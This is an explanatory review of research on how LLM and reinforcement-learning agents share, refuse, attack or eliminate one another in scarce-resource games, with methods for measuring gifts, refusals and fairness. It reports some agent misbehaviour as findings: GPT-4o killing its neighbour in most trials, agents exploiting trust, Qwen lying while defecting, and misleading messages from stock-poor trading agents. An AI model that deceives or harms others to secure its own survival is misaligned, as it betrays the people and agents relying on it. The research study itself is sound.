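# How AI agents share, refuse and exclude when resources run out in multi-player games

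## What happens in a game when a player runs out

Researchers study how AI agents treat one another when supplies run short by having several of them play a game in which each player needs a resource, such as food, energy, money or coloured chips, to stay in. Suppose four players must each give up one unit of food at the end of every turn. Three of them have five units each, while the fourth has none and has messaged the others for help. Any of the three can give the fourth player a unit, which keeps it in the game for one more turn. If they all refuse or ignore the message, the fourth player is out at the end of the turn. In some versions, they can also attack the fourth player and eliminate it before the turn ends.

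*So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of the board game of that name, dates the game to 1950 and credits it to Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. Nash and Shubik wanted it to capture their belief that people always look out for themselves. Four players start with chips of their own colour, and a player who has no chips on their turn must get one from another player or leave the game. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, adapted the game for AI players and removed the bargaining. In their version, a player with no chips on its turn drops out. This makes the game easier to use for training, but it provides no evidence about when AI agents rescue or refuse each other, because players can do neither.

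### How an agent makes a move

An LLM agent is a large language model that receives the rules and current state of a game as text and replies with its move. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) prints one such exchange in full. The standing instructions state that moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reaching a food source provides 50. They also state that an agent can share energy with others nearby, or attack and kill them for their energy, and that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero. At each step, the simulation sends the agent its current situation, which in this example is 343 units of energy, with ten food sources and four other agents in view. The model writes a summary and some thoughts, then fills in a form with its next action, gift, attack, message to neighbours and note to its own memory. Here it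 chose to stay where it was, gave nothing, attacked nobody, and sent a message promising to coordinate resource collection for the good of the colony.

The simulation acts only on the form, so a promise in a message does not give anyone food. A researcher who counts kind words will therefore get a different result from one who counts transfers. No one has trained the model on this game, so its behaviour comes from its general training and the prompt. For that reason, some designers keep the prompt minimal. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet die when their food reaches zero. The prompt lists the agent's state, its neighbours and the available actions, and gives no advice on strategy or cooperation.

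A language model can also write a strategy before the game instead of choosing a move every turn. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into computer code, which played all 20 rounds. People can read such a strategy before it runs, and hundreds of copies take little computing power. The drawback for this report is that the model never responds to a particular player who has run short, and the code receives only the number of players who cooperated in the previous round.

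A learned agent has no language model and starts out without knowing even the rules. It learns to play by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of such agents on Gathering, a game in which players pick up apples on a grid. Each agent sees a window of coloured pixels and has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, standing still, and firing a beam. Its neural network estimates the total reward that will follow each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it acts at random during training, which it does all the time at first and a tenth of the time by the end. After each step, the learning rule shifts the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus 0.99 times the highest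 estimate for the next situation.

In this game, agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at their rivals. Two hits remove a rival for a while but earn no points, so firing helps an agent only by leaving it the apples its rival would have eaten. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where a hit rival stayed away for long, and less where apples were plentiful. An agent trained this way takes another player's hunger into account only if that hunger changes its own reward, so the reward and the training explain its failure to help. An LLM agent, by contrast, has been trained on a great deal of text about hunger, charity and murder, so its failure to help needs another explanation.

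### The five games underneath

Most of the experiments adapt one of five games. Economists have studied four of them with people for decades, which is much of their appeal. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose well-studied games for *M3-BENCH*, a set of 24 games for language models, because theory supplies a prediction for each and many have human results for comparison. These predictions usually assume a purely self-interested player, one that cares only about its own payoff.

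In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and decides how much of it to leave to a second player, who has no say. If the dictator leaves 3 dollars, the payoffs are 7 and 3. A self-interested dictator leaves nothing, but *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites a pooled analysis of earlier experiments in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum.

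In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers a split and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. Human proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders reject 16% of positive offers, according to another pooled analysis that Cochard and Flage cite. An offer of 40% is therefore weaker evidence of generosity here than it would be from a dictator, because the proposer may fear rejection.

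*Conducting interactive experiments online* describes a version of the public goods game in which four players each receive 20 points and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each put in, so each point a player contributes returns 0.4 of a point to that player. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* calculates that each player ends with 32 points if all four contribute everything, but if one contributes nothing while the others still contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. A self-interested player contributes nothing, no matter what the others do. In a meta-analysis of 27 studies that *Aging and wisdom* reports, people contributed an average of 37.7% of their endowment.

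A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery, that is hard to fence off and that shrinks as people use it. In the version of Willis and colleagues, each player takes either a modest or a double portion, and what remains grows back. With four players and a stock of 16 units, a modest portion is 2 units and a double portion is 4. If everyone is modest, 8 units remain and grow back to 16. If everyone takes double, nothing remains to grow back. If only one player takes double, 6 units remain and grow back to 13.5, so the next modest portion is about 1.7. If everyone is modest from then on, the formulas show that the player who took double gains 2 units at once and loses about 0.7 over the later rounds. Each of the others also loses about 0.7 and gains nothing. A self-interested player keeps taking as long as its own gain exceeds its own share of the damage, and when all players reason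 this way, the stock collapses. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that human communities nevertheless often manage to hold back. Participants in one video-game-like experiment often did so by dividing the resource into territories.

Unlike the other four games, the survival game eliminates players whose supply falls too low. Each player's supply shrinks every turn, and the moves may include gathering, giving and attacking. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of one model try to last 13 turns. Each loses one unit of power per turn, and a player that reaches zero is out for good. In the scarcest condition, everyone survives if each draws 2.5 units from a shared battery. The main payoff is staying in, and the self-interested move depends on what the rules reward.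 A player whose only goal is to last has no reason to give unless the gift is likely to be returned, and has a reason to attack only if the attack brings it food or safety. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), players can win together by reaching the last turn or alone by eliminating all the others. Mohammadi and Yavari cite psychological research in which scarcity often drives self-interested and unethical behaviour in people, but the human comparison is much looser here than for the other games because laboratory experiments don't let participants starve.

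### Not giving, refusing, taking, removing

Reports on these games often fail to distinguish four things that one player can do to another. The mildest is not giving. A dictator who keeps the 10 dollars has not given, but nobody asked for the money and nobody was in danger. Refusal requires that another player is in need and that a gift was possible. A clear case is when a player declines a request. Passing over someone in visible need also counts, but the researcher should then be able to show that the player with the food noticed the need.

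In a simulation, Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found almost no transfers of power between agents. The rules allowed a transfer only when giver and receiver stood at the same discussion table, and walking there used up moves, so the low count doesn't establish that the agents refused to help. Establishing refusal would require cases in which an agent stood at the table with a dying neighbour and kept its power.

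Taking means reducing what another player already has. Economists study it by changing the dictator game so that the dictator can also take some of the other player's money. In 2014, Zhang and Ortmann re-examined the experiments pooled in Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) and found that dictators gave significantly less when they could also take. Giving nothing is the meanest possible choice in the ordinary game but a middling one when taking is allowed, so the same gift can't be interpreted the same way in both games.

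Removal puts a player out of the game for good. It can happen without violence. In So Long Sucker with its bargaining intact, a refusal by all three others removes a player. Some attacks exclude a player only temporarily. In the version of Gathering that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses for strategies written by language models, two hits send a rival away for 25 steps, and an agent might well treat this more lightly than killing. In Masumori and Ikegami's game, an attack kills the victim and gives the attacker its energy, so the attack rate alone doesn't show whether the attacker wanted the energy or wanted a competitor gone.

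A small experiment by the same two researchers separates the acts better than most. Two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and never shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3% and never attacked. GPT-4.1 did neither. In a study that recorded only sharing, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would both score zero, although GPT-4o usually killed its neighbour and GPT-4.1 never did. The percentages are weak evidence because they are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. The newest models tested date from 2025.

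### What "fair" can mean

Deciding whether an agent behaved fairly is harder than deciding whether it attacked, because people use the word "fair" in at least three ways. Suppose four players must divide 10 units, which is exactly enough for all of them to reach the end of the game. One player needs 4 units and the others need 2 each. If they divide the units equally, each gets 2.5, so the player who needs 4 drops out and the other three each finish with half a unit they didn't need. If they divide the units by need, everyone stays in.

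Fairness can also mean applying the same rule to every player, whatever the outcome for each. Drawing lots to decide who goes without treats all four players alike, but may leave one with nothing. The game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* does something similar by randomizing the order of attacks each turn, so no seat has a lasting advantage, though one player is still attacked first.

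Economists have mostly formalised the equal-shares sense. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Cochard and Flage use, a player who ends up with *x* while the other has *y* gets the utility

*x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α measures how much a player minds being behind, and β how much it minds being ahead. Both are zero for a purely self-interested player. A dictator splits the money evenly if β is above one half and keeps it all if β is below one half. An ultimatum responder rejects any share smaller than α/(1 + 2α), or a third of the money when α is 1. The formula has no term for need, so it does not distinguish a player one unit short of survival from one with a comfortable margin if their payoffs are the same.

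Many experiments can't tell these senses apart. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, all four agents lose power at the same rate, so an even split and a split by need are the same. An agent that drew exactly 2.5 units could be following either principle, or neither and just drawing what it needs for itself. Xie and colleagues raise the same difficulty about motives in general. An agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit the others' trust when it would gain the most, and someone measuring only its cooperation rate would mistake most of that behavior for goodwill. This leaves open what AI agents do to players in need and how to find out.

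## Setting the shortage and deciding what to count

The designer of such a game has to decide how much of the resource there is, what a gift takes from the giver and what it brings, whether players benefit from removing another player, whether several players can win, and whether they can talk. These choices determine what a researcher can infer about an agent from a gift or a refusal, so two studies can report the same gift rate but support quite different conclusions about their agents.

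### How much there is and how much players need

The sufficiency ratio is all the resource available divided by what all the players together need to stay in:

sufficiency ratio = total resource / sum of the players' needs

Suppose four players need 3 units each, or 12 in total, and hold 13 between them. The ratio of units held to units needed is 13/12, or about 1.08, so all four can stay in if those with more than 3 units pass on enough of the excess. If a player drops out, it is because others kept units they didn't need.

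If they hold only 9 units, the ratio is 0.75, and at least one player must drop out whatever anyone does. Sharing equally can make things worse, because each player gets 2.25 units and all four drop out, while giving three players 3 units each keeps those three in. A refusal in this game doesn't by itself show whether an agent is selfish or has worked out that its units would be wasted on a player it couldn't save.

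*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) runs one fishing game at three levels of supply. Five LLM agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round, or 35 in total. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. An agent that catches too little draws on its savings, and when these can't cover the gap it is out for good. In the easy version the lake can supply 50 units a round indefinitely, a supply-to-need ratio of 1.43. In the middle version the lake shrinks until it supplies only 32.5, but the early surplus brings the average over the whole game to exactly 35, a ratio of 1. In the hard version the supply falls to 28, so the ratio ends at 0.8.

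Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two Qwen 3.5 models, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3. Each played each version five times. When the groups had no power to make rules, they reached the last round with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs in the easy version (ratio above 1), 5% in the middle one (exactly 1) and none in the hard one (0.8). Nearly half the groups failed in the easy version, even though there were enough fish for everyone to stay in the game. At a ratio of exactly 1, a single round of overfishing can leave someone to starve, and failure was almost as common as at 0.8. A researcher who wants to study refusal rather than bad planning needs a ratio comfortably above 1.

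When a resource collapses, it also helps to check whether the agents could have prevented it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes two control conditions for this purpose, one with abundant supply and one in which demand exactly equals what the resource can replace. It also calculates what a single planner controlling everyone's use could have achieved. If the planner could not have sustained the resource either, its collapse does not show that the agents managed it badly.

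Cutting the supply doesn't always lower the ratio by as much as the designer intends. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by doing jobs and spend it on deciding what to do. Halving the jobs from 12 to 6 a round shortened the active life of the larger models, but the three small models still lasted to the end. In the cooperative setting, two of the small models earned more per unit of energy spent than before. A likely reason is that a shorter list of jobs takes less energy to consider, so the cut would have lowered the agents' needs along with their supply. A study should therefore report the ratio itself as well as the size of the cut.

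Changing the ratio of capacity to agents can even reverse a result. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven very small language models, from the GPT-2 generation, decide each round whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. No agent knew the capacity. Groups of varied agents that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than simple agents that each tossed a weighted coin when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when there was room for more. The comparison favors the simple agents at low capacity, because Johnson set their coin's odds to the capacity divided by the number of agents, which is close to the right answer. Still, the reversal shows that results from one level of shortage may not hold at others.

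### An early experiment that varied scarcity

*ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a water auction in a town with a drought, one of the first experiments in which the researcher sets the scarcity. The auction runs on Alympics, a Microsoft Research Asia platform for games between LLM agents. The researchers invented the game because, in preliminary trials, the models identified classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated the textbook conclusions.

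Five residents, each played by a 2023 version of GPT-4, try to survive for 20 days. They need 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units of water a day and earn $70, $75, $100, $120 and $120. Every day each resident submits one sealed bid for its full requirement. The town serves the highest bidder first and continues until the remaining water can't fill anybody's requirement. Residents start with 8 health points and can have at most 10. A resident loses 1 point on the first day without water, 2 on the second in a row, 3 on the third, and so on. A day with water restores 2 points and resets the count of days without it. A resident whose health reaches zero is out.

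Mao and colleagues ran ten games at each of three levels of supply. The town had 10 to 20 units a day in the low condition, 15 to 25 in the medium and 20 to 30 in the high, while its five residents needed 50 in total. The resource satisfaction rate, which they define as the expected supply divided by the survivors' total requirement, starts at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. Based on the survival rates they give for each resident, an average of 1.8 residents survived in the low condition, 3.8 in the medium and 4.9 in the high. All the differences in survival were statistically significant. Giving the agents jobs and personalities made no significant difference.

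Nearly everyone survived on half the water they required because the requirement assumes drinking every day, and residents can live without doing that. A resident who drinks on two days out of five, with one dry day and then two dry days in between, gains 4 health points and loses 4, and can go on like that indefinitely. The town therefore needs about 20 units a day instead of 50, which raises the three ratios from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to roughly 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The new ratios match the survival figures far better, although they ignore the water left over when no requirement fits, and the starting health gives everyone some extra margin. A sufficiency ratio should define need as the amount that keeps a player above the survival line, because a more generous definition makes a game look harsher than it is.

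Dividing by the survivors' needs causes a different problem, because the ratio rises whenever someone dies. In the low condition it rose from 0.30 at the start to an average of 0.83 at the end. In two of the ten games it ended above 1, which Mao and colleagues treat as the point where competition ends. The town had no more water than before, but only one resident was left.

When water was scarce, survival depended largely on income. In the low condition, the two poorest residents each survived one game in ten, while David, who earned $120, survived seven in ten. Prices rose fast in the early days and fell later, as residents died and the others learned how their rivals bid. Mao and colleagues also suspect that early winners overpaid, because only 40% of those who won water on the first day survived to the end, compared with 80% of those who won on the second. That evidence is thin, since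 it comes from ten games and the survival rate falls to 10% for fourth-day winners and returns to 80% for sixth-day winners.

The only move in Alympics is a bid, so residents can't give each other water or lend money. On day 7, for example, the town had 19 units of water. Bob and Eric each had 1 health point left and needed 21 units between them, so the town couldn't save both. Eric bid $300 and Bob bid $200, so Eric drank and Bob died. The last 7 units went to nobody because the smallest requirement was 8. The daily prompt also told every agent that survival was the most important thing. Alympics therefore provides good evidence that the supply level changes prices and deaths among GPT-4 agents, but it can't show whether those agents would have shared.

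### What a gift costs and what it brings

If players can give, the designer has to decide how much the receiver gains compared with what the giver loses. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses the standard donation game, in which the giver loses *c* units and the receiver gains a larger amount, *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, every gift makes the group 2 units richer. A purely self-interested agent still gives nothing if the players meet only once, and in a repeated game it gives only if a reputation for giving makes others more likely to help it later. Agents that give often in a repeated game may therefore be doing so for that reason. The simplest way to test this is to include a round in which nobody will ever learn what the giver did.

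*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a version of the dictator game in which the other player receives only a quarter of what the dictator gives up, so a gift of $40 delivers $10. An agent that keeps everything in this version may be selfish, or it may object to destroying $30 to deliver $10.

In a survival game, these losses can make rescue impossible. Suppose the four players from before hold 8, 4, 1 and 0 units and need 3 each. The first player can spare 5 units and the second can spare 1. If gifts arrive whole, these 6 units cover the 5 that the other two players need. If only a quarter arrives, the other two get at most 1.5 units between them, which is too little to save even the player who is 2 units short. The sufficiency ratio is 13/12 in both games, although neither player can be rescued in the second. Designers who make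 gifts lossy should work out who can still be saved after the losses.

How much a player gives up by sharing also depends on how many turns are left. If the player with 8 units has many turns to go and can't count on finding more, its 5 spare units are its food for the next turn and part of the one after, so refusing to share them could be ordinary caution. On the last turn, the spare units are worth nothing to it unless the rules reward leftovers. If they don't, refusing to share then is about the clearest possible evidence of unwillingness.

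### Whether removing a player pays

In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, an agent that kills another takes its energy. To distinguish attacks for food from attacks out of hostility, a game also needs a kind of attack that gains the attacker nothing. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. An agent can rob another, which transfers health points to the robber, or fight it, which does damage but brings the attacker no health. Agents can also give health points away. An agent that robs when it is hungry and never fights is probably attacking for food, while one that fights without being threatened has some other reason.

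Zhou and colleagues assign each agent a moral type in its prompt, such as selfish or caring about everyone in the group, so their experiment can't show what a model prefers by default. They describe the individual behaviour as instruction-following and study only which type comes to dominate the population. Another researcher could keep the two moves and drop the assigned types.

Removing an agent can help the others even if they take none of its resources, because fewer agents then share the supply. In the hard version of Rehm's fishery, the lake ends up supplying 28 units a round, but five agents need 35. If the group removes one agent, the remaining four need exactly 28. This raises the ratio of supply to need from 0.8 to 1 and makes survival possible for those four, so an agent that votes for the removal may be trying to save the group. In the easy version, the lake can already feed everyone,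 so the same vote needs a different explanation.

To find out whether agents remove others for no material reason, a designer has to make the victim's holdings disappear with the victim and reduce the supply by the victim's share. Agents that still attack can't be doing so for food, although in a game with a single winner they may be doing so to win.

### One winner or several

The sufficiency ratio loses most of its meaning in games that allow only one winner, such as So Long Sucker. Four players may have twice what they need, but the rules still require three of them to be eliminated. A gift can keep another player in for a while, but a giver who wants to win must eventually outlast that player. Giving is therefore usually a way to gain an ally or to keep a weak rival in the game as a check on a strong one. Refusing is often good play, and a generous person who had agreed to play to win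 would refuse too.

When there is enough for all and everyone who lasts to the end wins, a player's refusal to share despite having plenty to spare needs explaining. When there isn't enough for all but several players can still win, somebody must lose, and researchers can study how the players choose who. Pooling results from these games with results from single-winner games will make the agents look inconsistent, when they may only be responding to different rules.

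One way to separate an agent's character from its instructions is to run the same game twice and change only the winning condition. In the first run, every player remaining at the end wins, and in the second, only the last remaining player wins. An agent that gives freely in the first run and never in the second is following the goal it was given. If an agent refuses in both runs while it has plenty to spare, the goal alone doesn't explain its refusals.

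### Whether players can talk

Without messages, a player in need can't ask for anything, so researchers can only count a less certain kind of refusal, in which another player could see the need but didn't help. In Willis and colleagues' study, players are anonymous and can't see how any single player is doing, so they can't refuse anyone even in this way.

Messages also change how much players cooperate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot with a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. When the players were four different models, letting each send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. A player gains nothing by letting down a group that is cooperating, so the silent players were probably unsure of one another rather than greedy. The same confusion can arise in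 a survival game without messages, where two players may both keep their food because each expects the other to rescue a third.

The effect of communication on cooperation depends on who hears the messages. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares six model families in a game where group members choose how much to contribute. Average cooperation rose from 59% in silence to 92% when members could talk in public. With private messages alone, it reached only about 70%, and Gemini's rate fell from 55.5% in silence to 31.5%. The paper attributes the difference to private messages allowing side deals and unenforceable promises, while public messages create norms that the group then follows. With full communication, Grok rose from 4.5% to 95%, but Qwen reached only 62% and often lied while it defected. Describing a game only as "with communication" is therefore too vague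 for comparing results.

Agents that can talk can also lie about being in need. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines agents that trade with one another over a long period. The odds that an agent sent a misaligned message, such as a misstatement of fact, were 1.58 times as high when its stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. The finding is shaky because a language model labeled the messages. When other models did the labeling, the odds ratio fell to 1.36 or 1.31, neither clearly different from no effect. The agents short of stock may have misled others to get supplies, or may merely have stopped checking their facts. In either case, a researcher should compare every plea for help with what the player actually held, so that turning down a false plea isn't counted as refusing a player in need.

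Xie and colleagues run every game both with and without talk, using 11 models and 50 people. The difference between the two versions measures the effect of talk, and the silent version shows what agents do when nobody can ask, promise or threaten.

### What to count

The raw number of gifts is a poor measure because some games offer far more chances to give than others. The following measures allow for this:

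- Gifts per opportunity: the number of gifts divided by the number of times a player could have given to another player in need.
- Refusals per request: the number of requests declined or ignored, divided by the number of requests from players in need to players who could have helped.
- Removals per opportunity: the number of removals divided by the number of times the rules allowed a player to remove another.
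- Survival rate: the players still in at the end divided by the players who started.
- Lowest share: the smallest amount any player holds divided by the total that all players hold.

All of these are easy to calculate once the researcher has decided what counts as an opportunity, but that decision can change the result by a factor of two. Suppose four players hold 8, 4, 1 and 0 units and each needs 3. Two players have units to spare and two are short, so there are four pairs of a possible giver and a receiver in need. If everyone moves at once and the first player gives to both players in need, the gift rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%. But the second player has only 1 unit to spare, which isn't enough to save either of them. If an opportunity only counts when the giver could save the receiver alone, there were two opportunities and the rate is 100%. Either definition is valid, but researchers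 have to state which one they use.

The number of refusals per request also has a weakness, because it depends on who asks. A model that never asks for help is never refused, however little the others would have given. When all the players are the same model, the measure combines how that model asks with how it answers. Researchers can separate the two by sending every model the same scripted request.

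The survival rate should be judged against what was possible, for example by dividing the number of survivors by the largest number who could have survived. With 9 units and four players who need 3 each, three survivors are a perfect result, although the plain survival rate is only 75%. Willis and colleagues similarly rescale total reward so that 0 is the worst result the game allows and 1 is the best.

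Researchers also have to decide whether removed players count as losses. Rehm's main measure counts a run as a success if the group reaches the last round and nobody starves, even if the group expelled members. When agents in the hard version could propose and vote on binding rules, 2.5% of runs succeeded. Giving the models extended reasoning raised this to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and so did a separate change that started the group with 100 units in a shared treasury. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 with the treasury kept all five. Rehm tracks removals separately and points out this difference, but a reader who looked only at the success rate would think the two changes were equally good for the agents.

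### How a removal can make a group look fairer

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole group. For *n* players who hold *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, take the difference between every pair of players, add up the differences, and divide by *n* times the total:

G = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (*n* · Σ*x*), with each pair counted once in the upper sum

For holdings of 8, 4, 1 and 0, the six differences between pairs of players are 4, 7, 8, 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 27. The total is 13 and there are four players, so the Gini coefficient is 27/52, or 0.52. If the first player then gives 2 units to the third player and 3 to the fourth, the holdings become 3, 4, 3 and 3, which is enough for everyone to stay in the game. The differences now add up to 3, and the coefficient falls to 3/52, or 0.06.

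Suppose instead that the others remove the player who has nothing, and that the researcher drops this player from the count. The remaining holdings are 8, 4 and 1. The differences add up to 14, and the coefficient is 14/39, or 0.36. Nobody gave anything and one player is gone, yet inequality seems to have improved. The other measures improve too if the researcher makes the same mistake with them:

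| | At the start | After the gifts | After the removal, counting three | After the removal, counting all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holdings | 8, 4, 1, 0 | 3, 4, 3, 3 | 8, 4, 1 | 8, 4, 1, 0 |
| Sufficiency ratio | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| Players with enough | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Lowest share | 0 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

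If the game runs until one player holds everything and the researcher counts only that player, the Gini coefficient is 0, which indicates perfect equality.

Economists have the same problem when they measure real poverty. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2007) points out that poverty falls on all the commonly used measures when a poor person dies of it, and proposes modified measures that don't count early death as an improvement. The problem is easier to fix in a game, because the researcher knows exactly who started and can keep every eliminated player in the count with a holding of zero.

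When all four players are counted, the Gini coefficient is 0.52 both before and after the removal, because the victim already had nothing. This correction stops the removal from looking like a gain in equality, but the coefficient still doesn't show that a player was removed. It also doesn't reflect how many players reach the survival line. If four players who need 3 units each split 9 units equally, the coefficient is 0 and all of them drop out. If three of them take 3 units each and the fourth gets nothing, the coefficient is 0.25 and three stay in.

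Rehm's results show that the coefficient can stay about the same even when far more agents die. Among groups with no power to make rules, it averaged about 0.08 in both the easy fishery and the hard one, but an average of 3.12 out of five agents survived in the easy fishery and 0.45 in the hard one.

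## How agents and people divide money when nobody is short

A study of refusal needs a baseline from a game in which nobody is short. Suppose an agent in a survival game turns down six of the ten players who ask it for food. If it normally turns down one in ten, something about the shortage changed its play, but if it turns down six in ten even when food is plentiful, the shortage made no difference.

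Studies of how agents and people divide money when nobody is short usually use the dictator and ultimatum games, because no player drops out and economists have decades of human results for both. The two games also complement each other, because only the proposer in an ultimatum game risks rejection.

### What people give

Engel pooled more than a hundred dictator experiments and found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average, though few gave close to that. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half, 5% gave everything, and the remaining 42% or so gave some other amount.

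How much dictators give depends a good deal on the setting. When the procedure hid each dictator's choice even from the experimenters, giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see who their recipients were and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52% of the money, and about 40% of dictators gave more than half. An LLM agent usually knows nothing about its recipient, as in the anonymous experiments, but unlike in those experiments, the researcher reads every answer it gives.

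In the ultimatum game, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) put the average human offer at 40%. An even split is the most common offer, and responders often reject offers below 20%. The average is 12 points above the 28% in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. That gap is only a rough estimate of how much more people offer because the other player can refuse, since the two averages come from different experiments with different participants. Offers also vary between populations, and *Social preferences across different populations* cites fieldwork in which people with more exposure to markets offered more in both games.

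### Why an aversion to being ahead leads to an even split

In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, α is the penalty for each dollar a player is behind and β the penalty for each dollar ahead. Suppose a dictator has a pot of size 1 and gives away a share *p* of no more than half. The dictator keeps 1 − *p* and is ahead by 1 − 2*p*, so the utility is

U(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − β(1 − 2*p*) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)*p*

Giving away one more dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, because the other player gains the dollar the dictator loses. Giving is therefore worthwhile if 2β is greater than 1, or β is greater than 0.5. With $10 and a β of 0.6, keeping everything has a utility of 4, giving $3 has 4.6 and giving $5 has 5. With a β of 0.4, the same three choices have utilities of 6, 5.4 and 5, so the dictator keeps all $10.

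Beyond an even split, each extra dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and puts them two dollars further behind, so their utility falls by 1 + 2α. Nobody with an α of zero or more gives more than half. The formula therefore predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, except those with a β of exactly 0.5, who are indifferent between all amounts up to half. Only about 53% of the people in Engel's data gave nothing or half.

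Language models fit this prediction better than people do. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3 families. Each agent started with the same amount of money as its partner and then received an extra $10 to $100 that it could share. Most models usually gave either nothing or half of the extra money, and rarely an amount in between. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to a continuous spread of gifts.

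This can make averages misleading. A model that gave half in 57% of its games and nothing in the rest would average 28.5%, almost exactly the human figure, but it would never choose an amount between nothing and half, as people often do. Researchers who want a baseline, and anyone who reads one, should look at the whole distribution.

Ma's results are a limited baseline. Every agent played a randomly drawn character with an age, income and personality type, so the results don't show what the models give without an assigned character. Ma also discarded games in which the model miscalculated the payoffs, which left 96% of the games for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's remaining answers may be unusual. The study came out in March 2026, but all ten models date from 2024.

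### Near-even splits, and how they disappear

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten downloadable models, including three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, three Mistral models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. In their unusual version of the dictator game, the recipient may reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so a self-interested dictator still offers nothing.

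The pie game came first, to check that the models could handle a division problem at all. One player cuts the pot in two and the other chooses a piece, so even a selfish player should cut it in half. The models tested did so almost every time. In the dictator game, most models again offered about half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little or nothing.

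The models gave away much less when advising a player than when playing themselves. When Cook and colleagues asked Llama 4 Scout to advise a player, it recommended giving about 1% of the money. When they addressed it as the player, it gave about 46%. Mistral Small 3.2 went from about 6% as an adviser to 29% when addressed as the player, and to 51% when the prompt described the game from the outside and then assigned it the player's role. One plausible reason is that an adviser should protect its client's interests, while a model playing for itself has no use for the money. People who decide the split in economists' experiments usually take home what they keep, so an even split by a model is weaker evidence of generosity than the same split by a person.

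Another doubt is that Phi 4 and Gemma 3 may have mistaken this game for the better-known ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Gemma 3 justified its near-zero offers by predicting that the other player would take something rather than nothing. Both arguments fit the ultimatum game, but in this game a rejection would have left the dictator better off.

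Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade to reduce the influence of textbook knowledge. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader keeps the full value. The discount stands for the gift, and the trader does best by offering none. Under this disguise, both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and the other models generally moved closer to zero. Cook and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the disguise works partly by steering the models away from the academic literature on these games.

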